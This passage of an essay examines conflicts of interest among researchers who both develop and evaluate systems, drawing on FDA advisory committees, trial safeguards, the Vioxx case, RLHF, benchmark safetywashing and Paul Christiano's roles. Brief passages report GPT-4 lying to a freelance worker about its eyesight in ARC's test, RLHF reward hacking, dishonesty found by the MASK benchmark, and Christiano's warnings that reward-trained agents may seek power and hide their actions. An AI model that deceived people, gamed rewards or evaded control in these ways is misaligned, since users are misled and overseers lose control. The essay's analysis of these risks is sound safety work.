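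In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) tested how much the ties matter. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and separated members tied only to the sponsor from members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors. The odds of voting for the sponsor were 1.49 times as high for members tied only to the sponsor as for members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, they were 4.97 times as high. If a member with no ties had an even chance of voting for the sponsor, the corresponding chances for these two groups would be about 60% and 83%. The 60% figure fits the gap of about ten percentage points that she later presented at a conference covered by AJMC, a medical journal's news site.

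Members with ties to several firms voted much like members with none. Their odds ratio was 1.16, which chance could easily explain. This might mean that competing loyalties cancel out, or that companies all want to hire the best experts, who are hard to sway. But the published p-value implies a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for the true ratio. That range includes 1.49, the ratio for members with exclusive ties, so the data do not rule out a similar bias among members with several ties.

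Two earlier studies had found no significant relationship between ties and votes. According to The Milbank Quarterly's press release *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), Pham-Kanter could detect one because she had a much larger set of votes. Members who owned a stake in the sponsor or gave paid talks for it also tended to vote more favourably, if they had no such tie to a competitor. Those who received honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor tended to vote less favourably. As with investigators, selection could explain part of this, since someone who already admires a drug is more likely to join its maker's advisory board.

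Dual-role researchers at frontier labs almost always have an exclusive tie. They draw a salary from one lab, often hold shares in it, and seldom do paid work for its rivals. If Pham-Kanter's pattern carries over, they fall into the worst of her categories, and someone who had advised several labs would be a safer judge of any one of them.

Removing conflicted experts has drawbacks. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded conflicted members from FDA advisory committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and they became more likely to vote for approval. If conflicts had been pushing approvals up, votes for approval should have become less likely. Less expert members may be worse at spotting holes in a company's case, though the mix of drugs under review may also have changed. The paper also found that expertise predicted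 votes better than financial conflicts did. Under the FDA's narrow definition, conflicts were only weakly linked to votes for approval, and under a broader definition, conflicted members were less likely to vote for approval.

This is the best evidence from medicine for the insiders' side, but it concerns the removal of a whole class of experts. A committee can also let such experts answer questions while others vote. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* covers a survey in which FDA advisers proposed letting experts with conflicts of interest take part, although some of those advisers may have had an interest in the answer.

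The rules on conflicts have also left gaps. Each committee includes a patient representative and a consumer representative. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to their conflicts than to the scientists'. Many of these representatives are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported in its summary of the study that more than half of them had such a connection at some meetings.

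In 2026 the FDA also chose advisers who had publicly taken a side. The agency was considering whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that people who promoted the drugs would help to judge them. FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. In July the panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe or effective, according to *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026). Nobody can say how a different panel would have voted, but because the vote was narrow, the choice of panellists may have decided the result.

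### Attachment to a method

People who promote a treatment may have no money at stake. Psychotherapy has few products to sell, yet its researchers have argued for decades about allegiance, the attachment to a favoured method. The problem is especially hard to avoid in psychotherapy because therapists always know which therapy they are giving. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists several ways allegiance could bias a trial. Therapists delivering the rival treatment may get poor training, the investigator's enthusiasm may affect how staff deliver the favoured one, and a disappointing result may go unpublished.

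Researchers who favour a therapy tend to find that it works better, but they may favour it because earlier trials showed that it does. In *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research*, Munder and colleagues tried to distinguish this explanation from bias, using 79 head-to-head comparisons from 48 studies of treatments for depression and post-traumatic stress. They found that researchers' allegiance to a therapy predicted the outcome more strongly in studies with weaker methods. If researchers simply favoured the therapies that work better, one would expect allegiance to predict the results of rigorous studies at least as well. The pattern suggests that weaker methods make it easier for researchers to influence the result in favour of their preferred therapy, perhaps without noticing.

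Humanistic therapy is built around the client's own experience and the relationship with the therapist. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* found that researchers who compared it with other therapies often favoured the other therapies. Many gave the humanistic group a version of the treatment that its own practitioners would not recognise as genuine. An earlier analysis of one humanistic therapy for depression found it as effective as other psychological treatments after adjusting for the researchers' allegiance to particular therapies. Similarly, the inventor of a new AI alignment method could compare it with an older one that they had not tuned properly.

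One remedy is for supporters of each therapy to plan and supervise their own part of the trial. Their allegiance then gives them a reason to deliver their treatment as well as possible, but someone else still needs to measure the outcome. The same meta-analysis treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas. Similarly, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for reporting trials, counts allegiances among the interests that may create a conflict, but says that having a conflict is not evidence of wrongdoing.

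### Eisner's two explanations

In 2009 the criminologist Manuel Eisner asked why programmes to prevent crime and drug use look better when the people who developed them run the trial. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009), a reply to Eisner, sets out the two explanations he considered. On the "cynical view", developers analyse the data in ways that favour success. On the "high fidelity view", the programme really does work better when its developer makes sure that staff deliver it properly. The dispute over dual-role researchers has the same structure, because a builder's skill and bias can both make the results look good.

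A trial can test the two explanations by having the developer run the programme and an outsider score the results. If skill explains the benefit, the benefit should remain, and within a single trial it should be larger where staff follow the programme more closely. If bias explains it, much of the benefit should disappear.

Two of the programmes that Eisner discussed provide conflicting evidence on the high fidelity view. Reconnecting Youth was a group programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use. Its developers had reported success, but independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and that the harm grew as staff followed the programme more faithfully, so better delivery could not have fixed it. Project ALERT aimed to prevent drug use among schoolchildren. Independent evaluators at first found no effect, but later found that it affected smoking and marijuana use in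 groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. This supports the high fidelity view, though researchers who look for a successful subgroup after a trial has failed can often find one by chance.

Sherman and Strang described a case from their own work in which the developers got worse results than independent evaluators did. Over more than a decade they had designed or directed 12 trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet the people they have harmed. They analysed the four Canberra trials themselves and found that the conferences made no difference on average to reconvictions. Independent evaluators analysed the other eight, seven in Britain and one in Indianapolis, and found fewer reconvictions among offenders who went through a conference. The reduction across the seven British trials was 27%.

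The British trials come close to the test described above, because Sherman and Strang ran the conferences while a team under Joanna Shapland at Sheffield University assessed them. Her team still found a benefit. Delivery was also steadier in Britain than in Canberra, where the police leadership kept changing, and that too fits the high fidelity view. But the British and Canberra trials differed in other ways, such as whether the conference replaced prosecution or was added to it. The assessment was also not completely separate from the developers. When the government asked them to comment on Shapland's draft, Sherman suggested analysing how often people reoffended, as well as whether they did. Shapland agreed, and that analysis produced the 27% figure.

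The facts are consistent with an insider either improving the report or steering it. Developers often know which measure is most sensitive to a real effect and which one will make them look good. A plan written before the trial would have settled the choice of measure when nobody yet knew the results.

Sherman and Strang also argued that independence does not make an evaluator neutral, since an outsider may want to discredit a popular programme or expect a negative finding to attract more attention. Their example is an experiment on police patrols in Kansas City in the 1970s, which became famous for finding that extra patrols made no difference to crime. Robbery differed substantially between its 15 patrol areas, but the study was too small for the difference to reach statistical significance. A larger trial about two decades later, with 110 crime hot spots, reached the opposite conclusion.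 In their own Canberra trials, by contrast, the developers looked for harm and found that arrests of Aboriginal offenders rose by more than 300% after conferences but not after prosecution in court. None of the independent evaluators reported a similar check by race.

Later evidence has not settled the matter. The protocol for the D*Phase study, a trial of therapies for depression, summarises a meta-analysis of whether patients do better when therapists follow a treatment closely and deliver it skilfully. Neither made a significant difference across mental disorders, though skill had a modest effect in depression. Skilled delivery is therefore a poor explanation for large gaps between developers' and outsiders' results in psychotherapy. It may matter more in prevention programmes. Durlak and DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies of these programmes and concluded that good implementation makes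 the effect two to three times as large. The importance of delivery probably depends on how much skill the programme requires. Training a frontier model requires a great deal, which favours having builders carry out the work, but scoring the results is a separate job.

### Blinded assessors, registration and the full record

Some safeguards in clinical trials work whichever of Eisner's two views is right. One is to have the outcome judged by someone who does not know which patients received the treatment. The developer can still run the treatment, but the assessor cannot favour those patients.

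Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) measured what happens without this safeguard. They used trials in which two assessors judged the same outcome but only one knew which treatment the patients had received. Any difference between their judgements therefore came from the assessors and not from the drug. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review of such studies, reports that for yes-or-no outcomes that call for judgement, the odds ratio was 0.64 times as large when the assessor knew the treatment, which exaggerates the benefit. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.43 to 0.96. Suppose half the patients get worse whether they take a useless drug or a placebo. An assessor with an average amount of this bias would report that 50% got worse on the placebo and only 39% on the drug, which would make the drug look useful.

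The effect nearly disappears when researchers pool all kinds of outcome, including objective ones such as death, which an assessor's hopes can hardly affect. A 2023 review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded from comparisons within the same trials that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits. The pattern may differ for harms. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found that blinding the assessors, who can judge only problems that somebody has already noticed and recorded, made no difference to the harms reported. But when patients or their doctors knew who was taking the drug, the estimated odds of harm were about a third lower.

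Blinding the people who assess outcomes takes little effort, but researchers still often leave it out. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) covers 258 large trials that four leading journals published in 2010. In 152 of them, at least some of the patients or staff knew which treatment each patient was getting. Most of these 152 trials needed someone to assess the main outcome, but few used a blinded assessor. AI labs could do the same when people grade a model's answers, by hiding from the graders which model or safety technique produced each answer.

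Blinding does nothing about a trial that its sponsor never publishes. Turner and colleagues (2008) found out how much this mattered for antidepressants, because the FDA had kept a record of every trial. Companies must register with the agency all the trials they intend to use to win approval, before the results come in. Turner's team took 74 registered trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each one in the medical journals. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the result:

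| The FDA's judgement | Trials | Unpublished | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48, or 94%, appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA's reviewers saw all 74 trials and judged that 51% of them showed this. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did. Most of the individual papers may have been accurate. The distortion came largely from which trials the companies published, so a reader could not have found it by checking any one paper more carefully.

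The FDA's reviewers had the full list of trials and the original plans, so they did not need to know more about depression than the companies' scientists did. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that regulatory review leaves companies less room to manipulate their analyses. A later study, *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, extended the record to 105 trials and described how negative trials came to look positive in print. In ten of the negative trials, the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one that had gone better. Without the FDA's files, readers could not have known that these trials had failed by their original standard.

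Publication rates show signs of improvement. The 105 trials include Turner's 74 and 31 newer ones. Subtracting Turner's figures from the totals suggests that companies published about 11 of the 16 newer trials that the FDA judged negative or questionable (69%), compared with 14 of 36 (39%) in Turner's set. The numbers are small, and publication does not guarantee an honest summary.

Registering trials with the FDA limits what a company can hide from the agency, but for years it did little for doctors who relied on journals. An AI lab that filed its full test results with a regulator but published only a selection would likewise leave users knowing less than officials.

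### Monitoring committees and the Vioxx trial

These checks all come after the trial, but a dangerous drug may harm patients during it, so someone has to look at the early results. Investigators are the wrong people to do this, because a doctor who saw that one group was doing better might steer the sickest patients towards it or stop recruiting. A sponsor with the same information might be tempted to change the endpoint.

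Large trials often have a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board. It usually consists of a few doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist or a patient representative. Normally, none of them works on the trial or for the sponsor. A statistician outside the trial team prepares reports showing the results for each treatment group, and the members discuss these in a closed session. They then recommend continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial, can in principle reject the recommendation.

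Monitoring committees need rules for when to stop a trial, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. If a drug has no effect and the committee tests for a difference at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% threshold each time, the chance that at least one test will look significant is about 14%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, statisticians decide before the trial begins on stricter limits for the early checks. Safety is harder to reduce to a formula, because a committee may have to judge a worrying rise in an event that nobody planned to measure.

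That happened in VIGOR, a trial that Merck began in 1999 for its painkiller Vioxx. The company wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. During the trial, the monitoring board decided it needed to look at heart problems as well. The trial continued to its planned end in March 2000, and patients on Vioxx had about five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen.

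Merck attributed the findings to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx damaging it. The trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. Merck gave the findings to the FDA in June 2000, and an advisory committee discussed them the following February, but the FDA did not change Vioxx's label until April 2002. A later trial found that Vioxx raised the risk of heart problems. That trial's safety panel stopped the trial immediately in 2004, according to NPR's *Q&A* (2006), and Vioxx came off the market worldwide.

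In 2006, an NPR investigation raised doubts about the independence of the VIGOR board. Its chair, Michael Weinblatt, had signed a contract with Merck that would pay him $60,000 for 12 days of consulting over two years. He received the first $15,000 a few weeks later. He signed after the board's last formal meeting, but while some patients were still taking the drugs. Weinblatt replied that he deeply resented any suggestion of a conflict, because the board had finished its work. Curt Furberg, a drug safety specialist at Wake Forest University, said the contract could look like a reward for loyalty.

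The contract does not show that Weinblatt misjudged the data, and a member with no prospect of work from Merck might also have let the trial go on. The naproxen explanation persuaded others who saw the results later. But the timing shows a weakness in rules that cover only current ties. A reviewer who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason to please it now but has nothing yet to disclose. An AI lab that hires staff from among its outside evaluators gives them the same reason to please it.

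NPR also found that a Merck employee sat on the board and took its minutes. This may have been the more serious problem, because closed sessions are meant to let members speak freely about results the sponsor has not seen, and they could not do that with the sponsor's employee in the room. In IEEE's terms, the board had weak managerial independence, regardless of its members' finances.

The monitoring board's role in a later dispute is also unclear. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* complained that the published report of VIGOR had left out three heart attacks. Thomas Schnitzer, who had run trials of all the main drugs of this type, told Pharm Exec that the independent board had set the cut-off date for collecting data on heart problems. On his account, this was why the cases were omitted, and Merck had not hidden them. Schnitzer was then leading trials for a company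 that had recently made a deal with Merck, which illustrates how hard it is to find an expert on a class of drugs who has no connection to its makers.

Even a compromised board was better than none. Merck also tested Vioxx in older people with Alzheimer's disease or milder memory problems, and one of these trials, protocol 078, had no monitoring board. An internal analysis found that patients on Vioxx were dying at about three times the rate of those on a placebo. In July 2001, Merck sent the FDA figures calculated with a method that made the difference look smaller: 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on the placebo. Without a board, no one outside the company was responsible for comparing deaths in the two groups as they happened.

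Merck's directors later commissioned John Martin, a former federal judge, to review the company's conduct. The review took 20 months and cost Merck about $21 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. Martin criticised some of the company's marketing but concluded that management had "acted with integrity". He had never developed a drug, so he had no allegiance to Vioxx, but he was not financially independent, because Merck paid for the review. Readers who doubted his conclusion had no easy way to check it.

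### How medicine divides the work

People who believe in a drug play a large role in its trials. Its developers propose the trial, choose the dose and train the staff, and outsiders are not generally expected to do this better. The safeguards apply to particular decisions that hope for the drug or financial interest could bias.

| Who | What they see | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and investigators | Their own patients and methods, but not the early results by group | The regulator, which can reject the trial's design or its conclusions |
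| Blinded assessors | Scans, records or patients, without the treatment | The trial team, within the written plan |
| Data monitoring committee | Early results for each group | The sponsor or steering committee |
| FDA advisory committee | The company's evidence and the FDA's analysis of it | The FDA |
| FDA | All the registered trials, published or not | Senior officials and the courts |

The timing of each decision matters as much as who makes it. The sponsor usually proposes the endpoint and may know best which one to use, but must record it before anyone has seen the results. The FDA can then compare what the sponsor promised to measure with what it reports. An AI lab's capability researchers could likewise help decide which test results should stop a release, as long as they did so before training the model and someone else held the record.

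The monitoring committee and the advisory committee are two of the groups with the closest view of the evidence, but they can only advise. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. When it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did so without asking the committee again. The number of committees it consulted also fell over the period.

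A company cannot lawfully market a new drug in the United States without FDA approval, so companies register their trials and hand over results they would rather not publish. An AI lab can voluntarily adopt blinded graders and a monitoring committee, but it can also drop them whenever it chooses, while a drug sponsor cannot opt out of the FDA's requirements.

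## Paul Christiano's roles at OpenAI, an evaluator, the US government and OpenAI's board

Paul Christiano has both developed AI and evaluated it, jobs that different people usually do in medicine. He helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, founded a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's models, led AI safety at a US government institute, and in September 2026 joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. All of these were safety posts, so whether he is a dual-role researcher depends largely on whether RLHF counts as capability research. People in the field have argued about that since ChatGPT came out.

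### How RLHF works

Christiano and his colleagues first used RLHF in 2017, to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict how a text continues, so it often ignored what a user had asked for. OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps:

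1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI used the rankings, for about 33,000 prompts, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to earn higher scores.

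The reward model gives each answer a numerical score. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

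In the third step, the main model can learn to produce answers that score well but nobody wants. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive text and ended up describing wedding parties whatever the prompt. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before the third step. The penalty does not help when the contractors' judgments are wrong. If they prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the reward model will learn to score the false one higher.

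### Why an alignment method became a commercial one

Christiano gave his reasons for developing RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong. He thought the simplest plausible way to align a model was to have people judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble with more powerful systems, because people might be unable to judge the consequences of a complicated plan, and a model might behave well only until nobody could correct it.

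He wanted to work on remedies, such as giving the human judges AI assistants. But these also required models to learn from expensive human judgements, and most machine learning researchers he had spoken to before 2017 thought that was impractical. He considered testing the idea with simulated feedback first, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that using real people would be more convincing.

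The InstructGPT results are outdated as a measure of AI progress, but they explain why RLHF became so controversial. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The contractors still preferred the smaller model's answers on prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

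The extra training also took little computing. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself, though this leaves out the contractors' pay. Ouyang and colleagues, who included Christiano, concluded that RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would. They wrote that, for these customers, aligning existing models was then more cost-effective than training larger ones.

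The small model was better than GPT-3 at using its knowledge to do what people asked, though it had no more knowledge. Doing what people ask is close to the definition of alignment and is also what customers pay for. Some of the changes made the model safer. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when users asked for maximally biased text, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it was better at following instructions. The researchers had allowed it to carry out harmful requests and left teaching it to refuse for later.

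### Christiano's assessment and the replies

Christiano published his 2023 post soon after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. He still thought his RLHF work had been worthwhile. His "wild guess" was that his research on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

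He gave several reasons for such a small number. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He also argued that holding back such methods would hide how capable models had become, making progress come later but more abruptly.

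One commenter replied that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the chat interface and easy access had mattered more, and that the underlying model had improved too. Once the commenter explained that the $10 billion was a share of $200–500 billion in total AI investment, Christiano said he could probably accept the figure. But he guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while the commenter estimated eight to 16. Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, of which RLHF was only one part.

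The same commenter also questioned whether others would have developed RLHF anyway. The commenter said that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT and who he thought would have done something just as good. The commenter replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have declined if someone had persuaded him that the work would speed up commercial AI. This is a good objection to the claim that capability researchers would have done the same work anyway, because the people most likely to do it were also concerned about safety.

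According to another reply, Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed RLHF without him, and did harm by making AI more capable if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims, answering that doing something earlier or differently can matter even if someone else would eventually have done it, and that harm has to be weighed against benefits. His answer addresses the logic of the argument but leaves open how large the benefits were.

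Christiano conceded that he had expected the more advanced methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, and that he was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF. He also thought the best argument that he and his colleagues had done harm was that they had helped train language models at all, rather than that they had worked on RLHF. That criticism applies to any safety researcher who helps build a frontier model in order to study it.

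Christiano was assessing a method he had helped to invent, so allegiance to it could have affected his estimate. The commenter also had a position to defend, having argued for years that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Nobody can rerun history without RLHF, so no experiment can check either estimate.

Whether work like RLHF counts as safety or capability research depends heavily on the test used. RLHF was meant to improve safety, but it had the kind of commercial effect that capability researchers aim for. Neel Nanda's test is whether work advances safety more than general capability. Applying it doesn't require guessing at motives, but it does require measuring the work's effect on both safety and capability.

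### Safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the overlap between safety and capability by asking whether models that do better on safety benchmarks (standard tests) are simply the more capable ones. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are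 unrelated, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
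| MT-Bench | Gives answers in conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at about 82%. Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could improve its results on those just by training a larger model. On others, such as those measuring sycophancy, larger models did worse.

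The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. A lab could report "calibration" using the Brier score, a common measure that had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, or using another measure that isolates the calibration error and had a correlation of only 20.1%.

MT-Bench is the benchmark in the table closest to what RLHF rewards. Its high correlation with capability doesn't establish that RLHF is capability research, because the comparison was between chat models that had already had post-training. Human raters had preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of a model more than 100 times its size, which would be impossible if preference depended only on capability. Both results make sense if RLHF produces a large improvement once, and capability then explains most of the remaining differences between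 models with similar training.

A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine may give less dangerous medical advice, which benefits patients whether or not researchers call it safety. But safety researchers should not take credit for an improvement that would have come anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also described "safety by association", in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They did not measure how often this happens. They also had a stake in their findings, because some of them had helped create benchmarks that did well in their analysis, including WMDP, though the senior author, Dan Hendrycks, had also helped create ETHICS, which did not.

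Later studies support the main warning and add some cautions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty and knowledge separately, whereas TruthfulQA mixes them. The researchers asked a model a factual question in neutral terms to find out what it "believed", then pressured it to say something else, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They counted conflicting answers as lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%). Several of the researchers had also worked on *Safetywashing*, so this was not an independent check of that paper's conclusions.

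In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an outside group, Wang, Han and colleagues, examined four tests of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) by running them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on the test's main measure, higher than five models that could partly distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. The link with capability again depended on the measure. Models with more general knowledge were better at R-Judge overall (a correlation of 0.71), but hardly better at recognising harmless records (0.16).

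That second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models. An apparent trade-off between two of the tests also disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18. The 2024 figures came from 26 chat models, and some of those figures could change similarly with a different set of models.

A researcher's reputation in safety gives a lab poor evidence that a technique makes models safer. A higher safety score is also poor evidence, unless someone has checked how much of the increase came from general capability.

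### From evaluator to government

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research, and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC also set up a group to test companies' frontier models. The group tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and found that it would lie to a freelance worker, claiming poor eyesight, to get help with a test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI gave the group early versions of the model but not the final one, and did not let the group retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. The group later became independent as METR, which now also sends evaluators to work inside labs.

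ARC was managerially independent of OpenAI because it chose its own methods and staff. Its technical independence was weaker. Christiano had not worked on GPT-4, but he had helped develop a method OpenAI used to train it, so he could have shared its builders' assumptions. OpenAI also decided what ARC could see, and was free to release the model regardless of ARC's findings.

In 2023 Christiano became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. He stepped down in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of a government agency called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That August, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to agree to give the institute access to new models before release, and Christiano had past ties to both.

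The reported objections to his appointment were about his beliefs. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* (2024) cited at least two anonymous sources who said that staff members and scientists had threatened to resign. The sources said that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had chosen Christiano herself, and that officials had rushed him through hiring without telling staff. Employees reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism "could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives priority to humanity's long-term future.

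Raimondo answered that the institute needed the country's top talent and that its new leaders were "the best in their fields". Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* (2024), which reproduced an Ars Technica article, treated the staff revolt as a rumour. The department's announcement, reposted as *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion* (2024), supported the claim of expertise by citing the evaluation group Christiano had started and his work on RLHF, which it called a "foundational technical AI safety technique".

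This answer does not deal with the objection, since an expert can still be biased. But the objection is hard to apply fairly, because almost anyone who knows enough to test AI models for catastrophic risks already has a view on how likely those risks are. Someone who thinks they are negligible is no more neutral than someone who fears them. It would have been easier to check whether the institute settled on its tests in advance and let others examine the results.

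In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Christiano became a senior technical adviser there and still held that post when he joined OpenAI's board.

### OpenAI's board

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company that the foundation controls. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* described him as joining both boards, but as an observer he can hear the company directors' discussions and cannot vote. He does have a say in the committee's decisions, alongside its chair, Zico Kolter, and the other members.

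In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called the numbers subjective. He also asked the public to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, a standard that is also sensible for his own work on the board.

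One of his main worries was that labs use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximise reward. He warned that this could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide their actions, and said recent incidents suggested the danger was real. RLHF belongs to the same family of methods, but any allegiance he feels to it has not stopped him from publicly criticising reward-based training.

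He has continued to warn of severe risks from AI since joining OpenAI's board. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reported on a lecture in Toronto that November, in which he told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. A week later, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) covered a podcast in which he said that the risk of a takeover in the coming year looked more like 10% than 1%. He argued that labs should stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security was too weak to prevent theft and an adversary with stolen methods could race ahead if labs later slowed down for safety. He thought that fixing security could take six to 12 months, and acknowledged that few people shared his view.

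This is some evidence that joining a lab does not quickly make a critic agreeable. But he had been on the board for only about two months, and he stressed on the podcast that he was speaking as a private citizen. His public warnings do not show how he votes in the committee, or whether he would try to stop a release that the other members supported.

### What the recusal covers

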